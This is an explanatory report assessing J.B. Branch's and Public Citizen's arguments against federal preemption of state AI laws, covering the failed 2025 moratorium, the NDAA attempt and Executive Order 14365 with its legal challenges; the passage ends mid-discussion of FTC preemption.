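# J.B. Branch and Public Citizen against federal preemption of state AI laws after the 2025 moratorium failed

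## Who J.B. Branch is, and how the first attempt to block state AI laws failed

J.B. Branch is a lawyer who runs federal policy on artificial intelligence at Public Citizen, a US consumer advocacy organization. Since May 2025 he has argued, in filings to Congress and statements to the press, against federal preemption of state AI laws. Preemption means that federal law displaces state law, because under the US Constitution federal law prevails where the two conflict. It matters for AI because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, while the states have passed many narrower ones. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites a count of 107 laws relating directly to AI that 41 states passed in 2024.

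The first attempt to stop states from enforcing their AI laws began in the House of Representatives in May 2025. It ended on 1 July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike it from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill and in December through an executive order. In 2026 the debate shifted to a set of federal bills.

### Branch and Public Citizen

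Branch's title was Big Tech accountability advocate during most of the events of 2025, and he still used it that December in *From Principles to Policy* (2025), his testimony to the House Financial Services Committee. By the spring of 2026, Public Citizen's *Get to Know J.B. Branch* (2026) listed him as AI governance and technology policy counsel in the organization's Congress Watch division. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center lists him as director of federal AI governance and technology policy, which looks like a newer title. His job covers AI accountability, data privacy, tech product safety, online platform oversight and children's online safety, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *J.B. Branch*.

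Before joining Public Citizen, Branch helped build Louisiana's automated system for expungement, which takes certain criminal records out of public view. He also advised the Justice Department on the privacy risks of tracking devices for people with autism. He applied to Public Citizen after hearing its co-president, Robert Weissman, speak at Harvard Law School. When Public Citizen asked what one thing he would change about technology policy, Branch chose enforcement by both "federal and state governments", and most of his case against preemption follows from that preference.

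Public Citizen, founded in 1971, describes itself as a nonprofit that works to keep government and corporate power accountable. According to Branch's filings, it had more than 500,000 members and supporters in May 2025 and more than one million that December. His colleague Ilana Beller, who leads the organization's work in the states, was directly involved in passing over 45 state AI laws, according to Public Citizen's profile of her. Branch is therefore partly defending his own organization's work when he describes those laws to Congress.

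### Floors and ceilings

In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, as Fu and Phillips-Robins recount, President Obama signed a federal law that barred states from requiring such labels and set a far weaker national standard. The federal law preempted Vermont's, which lost its force without the state legislature repealing it.

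Congress did not have to bar the states from regulating AI. A federal rule can be a floor, which leaves states free to require more, or a ceiling, which stops them from requiring more. Suppose Congress made every chatbot tell its users once that it is not a person. California could demand a reminder every hour for children if that rule were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling, even though the wording of the federal rule would be the same. A ceiling can also be strict. When Congress took over nutrition labeling, it wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change.

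Branch wants federal law to set minimum protections that states can exceed. His statement for a House hearing in May 2025, Public Citizen's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, called for a "nationwide floor of consumer rights and protections" drawn from the best state laws. In the December testimony, he accused Republicans of using preemption "not as a floor for protection, but as a ceiling for accountability." His main reason is that AI changes faster than Congress legislates, so someone closer to the harm needs the power to act.

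A federal floor does little to create the uniformity AI companies say they need, because each state could still add its own requirements. Ben Rossen, a lawyer at OpenAI, told a conference in 2025 that legislators had proposed more than 1,000 AI bills in six months, and that a state-by-state patchwork of rules for the most advanced models would be "really damaging," according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the case for national rules was strongest for the development of large models, where the market is national, but in September 2025 they found that the feared chaos of conflicting state laws had not yet occurred.

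### Who can preempt

The power to preempt state law belongs first to Congress. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes express from implied preemption. In express preemption, a federal law explicitly displaces state law, while in implied preemption, courts infer the displacement from the federal law's structure and purpose. In both cases, the Supreme Court treats the purpose of Congress as the "ultimate touchstone."

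A federal agency can also preempt state law, but only with power that Congress has given it. The Federal Communications Commission tried to dictate how state regulators account for equipment depreciation when they set prices for telephone service within a state, but in 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the Communications Act denied it that power. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the principle that an agency "literally has no power to act," let alone override a state's valid legislation, until Congress gives it power.

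Presidents are similarly limited. An executive order can displace state law only if a statute or the president's own constitutional powers authorize it. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, concludes that a president generally cannot preempt state laws alone. This limit mattered little in the summer of 2025, when the attempt went through Congress, but it became central once the White House took over.

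### The moratorium

Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025) reprints the House text in full. The text would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Automated decision systems included any computation, even ordinary statistical modeling, that produces a score or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. Steve Elkins, a Minnesota state representative, told the IAPP that the text would probably disable parts of his state's privacy law that never mention "artificial intelligence."

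States could still enforce criminal penalties and laws that made AI easier to deploy. They could also enforce generally applicable laws that treated AI the same as other systems that do a comparable job.

The text limited the states without setting any federal rule for AI companies to follow in the meantime. Branch made this point in May, when he told the House subcommittee that preemption on these terms "creates a vacuum," with no bill, timeline or plan for what would fill it. Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress does not typically preempt state law without replacing it. They add that the Supreme Court does not let Congress bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme regulating private actors in that field. A bare ten-year ban could have been challenged on that ground.

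The moratorium was part of a budget reconciliation bill, and the Senate's Byrd Rule restricts provisions in such bills that are unrelated to the budget. Senate Republicans therefore revised the moratorium to tie it to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a federal fund for state broadband. On 29 June, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, until then a leading Republican critic of the moratorium, announced a deal with its chief sponsor, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* described it as a five-year "temporary pause" for states that wanted a share of $500 million, with new exemptions for laws on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights.

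### Branch's objection to the revision

Branch responded the next day in Public Citizen's *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium ‘Revision’* (2025), saying, "This new language fixes nothing." He argued that the exemptions for child protection and consumer safety were "meaningless" because a "catch-all clause buried in the text" barred enforcement of any state law that placed an "undue" or "disproportionate" burden on AI systems. In his view, the clause undermined every consumer protection law the states had passed. He called the revision a Trojan horse and an immunity bill for Big Tech.

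Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium*, which is sympathetic to the compromise, quotes the disputed wording. Laws on the exempt subjects could apply to AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden," and in order "to reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes" of the law in question. Branch was therefore slightly wrong to treat the burden test as a separate prohibition, since it was a condition of the exemption. The distinction hardly helps the states, because a child-safety law that regulated AI and failed the test would have lost its exemption and the moratorium would have covered it again.

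Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Blackburn particularly wanted to protect, shows how the revised moratorium would have worked. The act protects musicians against unauthorized commercial use of their voices. It bans copying a voice by any technological means, without singling out AI, but LawAI, a legal research group, points out that the state obviously passed it in 2024 because AI had become good at imitating singers. The act fell into an exempt category, since the list included protection of a person's voice, but a court would then have considered the burden it placed on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, judged that the act would probably fail this second test, because it almost exclusively targets AI systems and their outputs and AI companies would bear nearly all of its effect. In that case, if Tennessee had accepted the federal money, it could not have enforced the act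 against a voice-cloning company for five years.

The first of two ways to try to rescue the exemption is to argue that the burden condition applied only to the last item on the list, "a body of common law" (law that judges make through their decisions). Arnold and Bullock reject this reading because a comma separates the condition from the whole list, and because common law is general by nature and so is the item least likely to burden AI in particular.

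The other argument that the ELVIS Act could have survived the moratorium is stronger. The word "disproportionate" doesn't specify what a court should compare. The act's burden on AI is plainly lopsided compared with its effect on other technologies. But a court could instead weigh that burden against the act's purpose, as the end of the clause seems to suggest, and a ban on cloning voices burdens cloning software about as much as that purpose requires. A judge could have ruled either way. Arnold and Bullock allow that other readings are possible, but they expected companies to litigate the question anyway, since the moratorium would probably have let any company sue to block a state's enforcement.

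Supporters of the deal thought these concerns were alarmist. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* says the new list clarifies an existing exemption, and predicts that states would be the ones to abuse it, by presenting AI rules as general law. States might have done so, but the prediction doesn't explain what "disproportionate" means. The privacy group EPIC (2025) read the clause much as Branch did.

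Branch was right on the main point, that the revision did not guarantee protection for the laws it named. "Meaningless" is somewhat too strong for an exemption that a state might have defended successfully in court. "Every consumer protection law" is much too strong, because the laws at risk were those that states had written with AI in mind. An ordinary statute against deceptive selling applies equally to a chatbot vendor and a used-car dealer, so it is hard to see how it would burden AI disproportionately.

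His statement also omitted that the moratorium was tied to federal funds, and that a state could have declined them and kept enforcing its laws. The IAPP reported confusion over whether the penalty applied to only the $500 million or the whole $42 billion broadband program. Two commentators whom Bullock quotes expected that California and New York could afford to refuse the money, but that smaller, rural states could not. The moratorium would therefore have been less sweeping nationwide than Branch suggested, though no better for a state like North Dakota.

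### The vote, and the warning

The deal lasted about a day. Axios (2025) reported that the "undue or disproportionate burden" language quickly drew objections, and Blackburn's office confirmed that the agreement was off. Branch had raised the same objection, but so had many others. Public Citizen's *Senate Votes 99-1 To Remove AI Moratorium From Budget* lists 40 state attorneys general and more than 130 advocacy groups among the moratorium's opponents, so nobody can credit the outcome to a single press release. Blackburn then joined Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in sponsoring the amendment that removed the provision early on 1 July.

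Branch has since cited the 99 to 1 vote as a bipartisan rebuke to the whole idea of shielding AI companies from state law. The vote is weaker evidence than that, because all 100 senators voted, so nearly everyone who had favored the moratorium must also have voted to strike it once the compromise had collapsed. Its supporters outside the Senate also had no reason to change their minds after one defeat. Microsoft and Meta had made the measure a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks had backed it.

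In *Stop AI Preemption*, a brief for other advocates written while the House text was still pending, Branch warned that Cruz planned a separate bill to block state AI laws permanently, and called it "the next big fight." On 16 September 2025, Politico reported that Cruz considered the moratorium "not at all dead."

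## The attempt to add preemption to the defense bill, November to December 2025

On 17 November 2025, two months after Cruz's remark, House majority leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News that Republican leaders were "looking at" adding a ban on state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual bill that sets US defense policy. He gave up the attempt on 2 December. The sponsors never published the ban's wording, so some of what Branch said about it is hard to check.

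### From Scalise's plan to his concession

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, called the idea "a poison pill" the same night and added, "we will block it" (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*). The following evening, President Trump endorsed the idea on Truth Social. He complained that state overregulation threatened the investment boom in AI and that some states wanted "Woke AI." Without one federal standard, he wrote, China would "easily catch us in the AI race." He told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*).

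Scalise and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, led the drive together and hoped to prevent new regulation in New York and California, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025).

Republicans on the committees that handle the defense bill were doubtful from the start. Representative Rob Wittman of Virginia told reporters on 20 November, "I think that's going to be out." He sympathized with companies that wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules but did not want to remove those rules without a thoughtful framework to replace them, according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. The Hill (2025) reported that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida also objected.

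The letters opposing preemption began on 19 November, when more than 200 organizations, including Public Citizen, wrote to the leaders of both chambers and of the Armed Services Committees. Demand Progress' *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025) contains the full text. The California Attorney General (2025) wrote to congressional leaders on 21 November. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reported that other state attorneys general sent their own warning that month. MeriTalk reported that more than 280 state lawmakers, including some Republicans, opposed the plan.

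Probably the most damaging objection came from Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, who told Politico he would oppose the provision because the committees responsible for the subject had not agreed to it. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though he said leaders were "still looking at other places."

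### How a measure that neither chamber passed can enter the bill

The House and the Senate each pass their own version of the NDAA, and negotiators then work out a common text that both chambers vote on. Neither version contained preemption in 2025, as MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed preemption. The committee versions did have AI provisions, but these dealt with matters such as missile defense planning and data centers on military installations, according to Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* (2025).

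Congressional leaders can still agree to add new material to the common text. Members then have to accept or reject the bill as a whole. Lima-Strong mentioned a second route, a separate amendment when the bill reached the floor in December.

The sponsors wanted preemption in the NDAA partly because a separate bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats. The budget bill that carried the moratorium had needed only a simple majority. If preemption were in the NDAA, a senator who disliked it would have to vote against the whole defense bill to stop it. Negotiators were also discussing adding housing legislation and a repeal of sanctions on Syria to the bill that month, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

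Custom limits which outside measures can be added to the defense bill. Rogers explained that they have historically gone in with the consent of "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction," meaning the chair and the senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber. For AI preemption, one of the four was Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. She was unlikely to agree because she had co-sponsored the amendment that killed the moratorium in July.

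The bill's must-pass status also worked against the sponsors of preemption. Everett (2025), in *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*, reported on 1 December that congressional leaders would not let the AI dispute sink the defense bill. They removed the dispute from the bill by dropping the provision. PYMNTS quotes Scalise as saying that preemption is something "you have to build a separate coalition on."

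### Branch's objections

Public Citizen answered Scalise's announcement with a press release, *House GOP Attempts to Slip AI Preemption Into the NDAA*. The organization objected to the procedure, calling the defense bill "wholly distinct from tech regulation" and the use of it "highly inappropriate." Branch called the plan a "maneuver" but otherwise objected to preemption itself. He said it would strip away safeguards against real harms, and that Big Tech had spent months trying to block state laws "while refusing to support any meaningful federal AI safeguards." He again asked for a federal floor instead.

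The claim about refusing federal safeguards fits the proposal better than it fits the whole industry. Toward the end of the fight, Nathan Leamer, who runs an organization financed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed a federal framework. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* judged that the industry would have thought the framework too expansive six months earlier. It is unclear whether Branch would have called it meaningful.

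His fuller argument came on 10 December, in his written testimony to the House Financial Services Committee. By then the provision was dead. Branch gave three objections to the attempt:

1. It used the urgency of national defense as political cover for corporate immunity.
2. It would have overridden state civil rights, consumer protection and child safety laws without public debate or hearings.
3. It continued a Republican effort to win "blanket corporate immunity" through an unrelated must-pass bill.

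The first and third objections depend on how separate the bill's subject was from AI regulation. Branch was wrong to describe the NDAA as "traditionally reserved for military funding," since Congress also uses it for other subjects, as the housing and sanctions measures show. He had better reason to doubt the link to defense. Supporters could say that competition with China over AI is a security matter, as Trump did, but it's hard to see what a state law on hiring software or cloned voices has to do with that competition. The sponsors did not explain how blocking such laws would help the military.

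"Blanket corporate immunity" overstates even the moratorium, which would have left criminal penalties and generally applicable laws in force.

His complaint about hearings is the strongest of the three, because no committee could hold a hearing on language that nobody had published. But Congress had already considered the subject. Branch had filed a statement on preemption for a House hearing in May, and the Senate had debated and voted on the moratorium. He also summed up the sponsors' approach as "when transparency fails, try stealth." Bloomberg did describe a behind-the-scenes campaign, but it became public when Scalise spoke to a reporter and Trump posted about it the next day. Although the sponsors kept their text private, opponents knew their aim early enough to organize.

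### Was the language "nearly identical"?

Branch told the committee that Republicans had tried to insert "nearly identical AI preemption language" into the NDAA after the moratorium failed. In June he had quoted a clause of the revised moratorium and argued about what it would do. He could not do this in November because, as MacKenzie noted, nobody had released the text or even an overview of its scope and length. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) reported that the precise language was still unknown on 2 December. Two days later, after the attempt had ended, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) still did not specify what the text would have been.

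Some text did exist. Adams cites an Axios report that Cruz and Scalise had circulated proposed language on Capitol Hill. Branch may have heard about the text from someone who had read it, but his footnote cites only a 2 December story in The Hill. The Hill's preview of its coverage mentions "a provision banning state AI laws" but doesn't quote the provision.

Reporters described the measure's scope differently. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (Belanger, 2025) described a measure that would block states from passing AI laws for a decade, the same length as the House moratorium. Bloomberg's sources spoke of preempting "some" state laws. Politico reported that leaders were considering combining preemption with rules to protect children online, according to Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025). Such a provision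 would have differed from the moratorium, which set no federal rules. Lima-Strong expected the sponsors to need a narrower measure than their first versions to get through the Senate.

Branch therefore had good grounds to say that the aim was the same, but no public evidence that the language was. Public Citizen had been more careful in its November press release, calling the moratorium a "similar attempt." The organizations that wrote to Congress on 19 November had the same difficulty as Branch. They listed state enforcement actions that "this preemption language" would bar, but did not quote any of it.

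### The polls Branch cited

Branch wrote in his testimony that the public had "decisively" rejected the moratorium's premise that states must stop acting so that companies can stay free of oversight. He cited a September 2025 Gallup survey in which 97 percent of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations.

The figure is accurate, but the survey didn't test that premise. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that respondents disagreed about who should write the rules. Some 54 percent wanted the US government to do it, 53 percent wanted companies to work out a shared set, and 16 percent would let each company make its own. The answers total more than 100 percent, so respondents could evidently choose more than one. None of these results concerns the states, so someone who wanted Congress to write every AI rule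 and the states none could have been among the 97 percent.

In the same survey, 80 percent of respondents and 79 percent of Republicans said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. That result would have served Branch better, and the organizations that wrote to Congress in November cited it.

Branch's other polling was more than two years old, and his text gave no dates. He wrote that Americans reject self-regulation by the tech industry "by a 6-1 margin," that 72 percent prefer to slow AI development, and that 82 percent don't trust tech executives to regulate themselves. The last two figures come from a YouGov poll of 1,001 people on 18–21 July 2023, which Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported. The 6-1 margin probably comes from the same poll, since 82 percent distrusted the executives and 13 percent trusted them,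 according to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*. If so, Branch presented one finding twice. YouGov ran the poll nearly two years before the House wrote the moratorium, and its question about regulators concerned a federal agency, which 56 percent supported.

In November 2025 the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, and YouGov asked voters specifically about Congress "adding a provision to a military spending bill" to block states from regulating AI. Voters opposed it by 57 to 19 percent. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) from TechNet, an industry trade group, surveyed 1,978 registered voters on 22–24 November and found that 75 percent wanted a single national AI policy.

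These two results are compatible, because a voter can want one national policy and still not want Congress to block the states before it has written one. Wittman told reporters something close to this. Together the results support Branch on the NDAA. They lend less support to his broader claim, later in his testimony, that "consistent polling" shows Americans want federal law to be a floor and not a ceiling, because neither question offered people that choice.

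### The money

Branch also told the committee that Big Tech's political spending was behind the campaign for preemption. His figures came from *Robo-Trump* (Claypool, 2025), a report by a Public Citizen research director that the organization published on 21 November, during the NDAA fight. Claypool put the sector's influence spending at more than $1.1 billion.

| Category | Amount | What Claypool counted |
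|---|---|---|
| Political spending | $764.5 million | Spending by 12 tech executives and investors (some as couples) and one firm in the 2024 election cycle and 2025, including pledges |
| Lobbying | $314 million | Federal lobbying by electronics and internet businesses in the first three quarters of 2025 |
| Inauguration and ballroom | $48.6 million | Gifts and pledges for Trump's inauguration and the new White House ballroom |

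Claypool labeled each donor by political lean and calculated that 74 percent of the political spending came from donors he labeled Republican. Those he labeled Democratic, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the investor Reid Hoffman, gave about $103 million, and those he labeled bipartisan or single-issue gave another $94 million. Elon Musk alone gave $351 million, or 46 percent of the total. Without him, the Republican share falls to about 52 percent.

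Branch made a small error with these figures when he told the committee that "over 75 percent" of the $764.5 million went to Republicans. He also attributed the spending to "large tech or electronic companies," although nearly all of it came from individuals, and said it was "donated to Republican candidates," although Claypool had classified the donors, not the recipients.

The other two categories are also broader than they sound. The lobbying total covers everything the companies lobbied about, and the companies include Samsung and eBay. Nearly half of the third category is $22 million that Google is paying toward the ballroom to settle a lawsuit Trump brought after YouTube suspended him. That payment is different from an ordinary gift, although a company might well settle a lawsuit to please a president.

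In Public Citizen's *$1.1 Billion in Big Tech Political Spending Fuels Attacks* (2025), co-president Robert Weissman said that Big Tech was getting "a massive return on investment." The spending totals cannot show that. Much of the money went into the 2024 election, before the House had proposed any moratorium, and donors to Democrats can hardly have been paying for a Republican bill. Reporting on who met whom is better evidence of influence. Transformer reported that Trump endorsed the NDAA plan shortly after Leamer visited the White House, and Bloomberg reported that tech lobbyists were pressing lawmakers alongside the administration. These reports are good evidence that the industry worked for the provision. The provision still failed, and Transformer concluded that the industry had used up political capital "with little to show for it."

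### One strategy or several attempts

In the testimony, Branch described the moratorium, the NDAA attempt and the leaked draft of an executive order against state AI laws as one "intentional Republican strategy" with three steps. Republicans would first try to freeze state enforcement through Congress, then "smuggle preemption into must-pass legislation" if that failed, and finally override the states through executive action.

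There is solid evidence that the White House and House leaders coordinated in November. Cruz told Fox News that "it is the White House that is driving." Everett reported that House leaders were pursuing the provision at Trump's request, and that Trump might take executive action if they dropped it. According to The Hill, House leaders asked the White House to delay an executive order while they tried the defense bill. The people involved were therefore treating the bill and the order as two ways to get the same result. Cruz and Sacks had also worked for the moratorium.

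The sequence is less convincing. The draft executive order leaked on 19 November, two days after Scalise announced his plan and almost two weeks before he abandoned it, so the White House had prepared the third step before the second failed. Under the draft, Sacks would also help prepare a legislative proposal for Congress, Government Technology reported, so the White House still intended to seek legislation. The first step was also much like the second, because the moratorium too was an unrelated measure in a large bill that Republicans badly wanted to pass.

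"Republican strategy" is also too broad. Republicans controlled both chambers, and the provision failed largely because some of them refused to support it. Rogers withheld his agreement, and Senators Josh Hawley, Marsha Blackburn and Ron Johnson welcomed the defeat. Branch acknowledged "bipartisan opposition" in the same testimony. The effort is more accurately described as a campaign by the White House, a few Republican leaders in Congress and their industry allies, who had wanted preemption since the spring and tried whatever means were available. There is no public evidence that they planned the three steps in advance.

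Branch correctly predicted that supporters of preemption would turn next to an executive order. The White House had reportedly shelved the order in late November, but on 5 December Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) reported that it was under consideration again. Trump signed it on 11 December, the day after Branch's testimony.

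## The executive order of December 2025 and Public Citizen's legal objections

Executive Order 14365 directs federal officials to sue states over their AI laws, withhold money from those states, and look for existing federal powers that might override the laws. The order does not itself cancel any state law. At the signing ceremony, Trump said that AI developers needed "a central source of approval" and could not be expected to get 50 approvals from 50 states, according to Hendrix's *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation* (2025).

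### What the order tells each agency to do

Public Citizen analyzed the leaked draft in its *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* on 21 November, three weeks before the signing. The table compares its findings with the instructions in the signed order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). "Non-deployment" funds are BEAD money that states would spend on something other than building broadband networks.

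| Part of the order | Instruction | Public Citizen on the draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force (section 3) | The Attorney General sets up a unit within 30 days whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | Gives the Justice Department no new power, but aims to discourage states from passing laws |
| List of "onerous" state laws (section 4) | The Commerce Department publishes it within 90 days | Probably has no legal effect, so probably not open to challenge |
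| Broadband money (section 5(a)) | Commerce denies BEAD non-deployment funds to states on the list, as far as federal law allows | States will probably sue; the sum at stake is unclear |
| Other grants (section 5(b)) | Agencies assess whether they may require states to have no conflicting AI law, or to agree not to enforce it | States would probably sue over any such condition |
| Federal Communications Commission, FCC (section 6) | The FCC considers a disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws | The draft names no statute that gives the FCC this power |
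| Federal Trade Commission, FTC (section 7) | The FTC explains within 90 days when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | Unclear whether the FTC would claim to preempt anything or only give its opinion |
| Draft legislation (section 8) | Two White House advisers write a preemption proposal for Congress | Not open to challenge, because Congress can reject it |

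Public Citizen concluded that the draft order "does not directly preempt or invalidate any state AI law." Bullock, who works at LawAI, reached the same conclusion about the signed version. Public Citizen slightly overstated the FCC's task by describing it as a rulemaking "to adopt" a federal standard. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) reports that the draft called for a proceeding "to determine whether to adopt" one, so the FCC could comply and still decide against a standard.

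The White House changed the tone of the draft order more than its substance. The draft, titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy," attacked SB 53, a California law that requires developers of the most advanced models to write safety protocols, and dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion." The signed order omits all of this and criticizes only one state law by name, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination." Bullock thought the omission made federal action against SB 53 and similar laws "merely probable" rather than "virtually certain."

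The signed order also added exemptions for state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI. These exemptions appear only in section 8, so they limit what the advisers may propose to Congress but do not stop the Task Force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one. The White House published its framework for the legislation in March 2026. David Sacks said at the signing ceremony, "kids safety, we're going to protect," but that was a promise about how officials would use their discretion. Bullock doubts that they could keep it consistently, because "child safety" is a loose category and states could redraft many of the laws the White House dislikes to fit it.

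### The claim about interstate commerce

A president's policy is not itself federal law, so the Task Force has to challenge state laws in court one at a time. To win, it must show that the state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law that Congress authorized, as Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains.

Kevin Frazier, an AI fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, bases his defense of the order on this limit. In *Trump AI Executive Order Protects Americans From Tower Of Babel Approach*, he argues that the order gives the Attorney General no new authority, cannot affect a valid state law, and only makes AI the department's top priority. Public Citizen agreed that the order gave no new authority. It objected that the government would choose laws to challenge because they conflicted with a policy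 of minimal regulation, and would sue before states had fully implemented them. That is a fair political objection, but a court would still decide only whether the state law was valid.

The first ground the order suggests is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has passed no law. This limit is called the dormant commerce clause. Courts usually strike down state laws that favor local businesses over outsiders. They strike down a law that treats both alike only if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" relative to its local benefits. The Supreme Court set that test in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), when it rejected an Arizona requirement that cantaloupes grown in the state be packed there.

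Supporters of the argument generally accept that state AI laws do not favor local companies, so they rely on *Pike*. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, argued in September 2025 that proposals such as New York's RAISE Act, which sets transparency rules for advanced models, were unlikely to bring the promised safety benefits. Bullock answers that weighing those benefits is the legislature's job. He cites *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California animal welfare law despite its effects on the national pork market. Justice Gorsuch wrote that such choices "usually belong to the people and their elected representatives."

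In his best argument, Frazier compares state rules on the development of AI to one state redesigning the engine of every car. He accepts state rules on its use, which he compares to speed limits. A company can easily show users in Colorado a different notice, but training a separate model for them would be expensive. If Colorado dictates how a model answers, the rest of the country may have to use the same model.

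The Harvard Law Review essay replies that technology has made state-by-state compliance easier. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal court struck down a New York law on online adult content because publishers could not tell which readers were in New York. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law and acknowledged how much the internet had changed. Companies can now locate their users and switch features on or off by state.

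This reply works for a chatbot's features but less well for training. *Paxton* was also a free speech case and did not decide any question about interstate commerce. *Ross* answers Frazier better. In that case, farmers outside California had to change how they raised pigs if they wanted to sell pork there, which is close to Frazier's engine example, and the Court still let the law stand. Bullock concedes that the Task Force might successfully challenge some other state law, such as one that exempted local developers from burdensome rules, but he expects the laws usually named in this debate to survive.

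### Conditions on money Congress has already granted

Bullock considers the funding provisions the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. Congress created BEAD in 2021 with $42.45 billion, and estimates of the non-deployment share exceed $21 billion. The moratorium threatened only states that accepted new broadband money, but under the order any state on the Commerce list could lose its non-deployment funds.

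According to the Harvard Law Review essay, a condition on federal money is valid only if Congress has authorized it, it relates to the program's purpose, and it is clear enough for states to make an informed choice. Authorization for the BEAD condition looks weak, since Congress set a formula for dividing the money and apparently gave the administration no general power to withhold it over unrelated policies. To connect the condition to the program's purpose, the order asserts that fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, and it is difficult to see how a disclosure rule for AI developers would obstruct broadband construction.

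States have won a similar case. The Transportation Department tried to make its grants conditional on cooperation with immigration enforcement. In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled the conditions unlawful because they exceeded the department's authority, were arbitrary, and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

BEAD would be harder to litigate. Its statute exempts the program's decisions from the general law that lets courts review arbitrary agency action. In suits under the BEAD statute, a court can overturn a decision only for something like corruption, fraud or misconduct. States could argue that this restriction doesn't apply to claims that the agency exceeded its legal authority, but courts accept such arguments only in narrow circumstances. Public Citizen predicted that states would sue but did not mention these obstacles. Even a state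 with the better argument about what Congress authorized could wait years for its money.

### Whether the FCC or the FTC can preempt

The FCC has the weaker claim to preempt. The Communications Act gives it authority over telecommunications, and AI models are not telecommunications services. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the FCC cannot override state regulators without authority from Congress. Even Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock calls a staunch supporter of preemption, concluded that using the act against state AI laws would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility." Public Citizen was therefore right to ask which statute the White House had in mind.

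The FTC can act against AI companies that deceive their customers. In its July 2026 announcement of a proposed policy statement, the agency said that a company could break the law by distorting a system's outputs to serve undisclosed ideological aims. That is a fairly ordinary application of consumer law. The proposal goes much further by stating that a state law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

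The argument that Colorado's law conflicts with federal law starts from its requirement that companies take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. To comply, a company might adjust its model's outputs, and the adjusted outputs might be false. Selling them as accurate would deceive customers, which federal law prohibits. If a company cannot obey both laws, federal law prevails.

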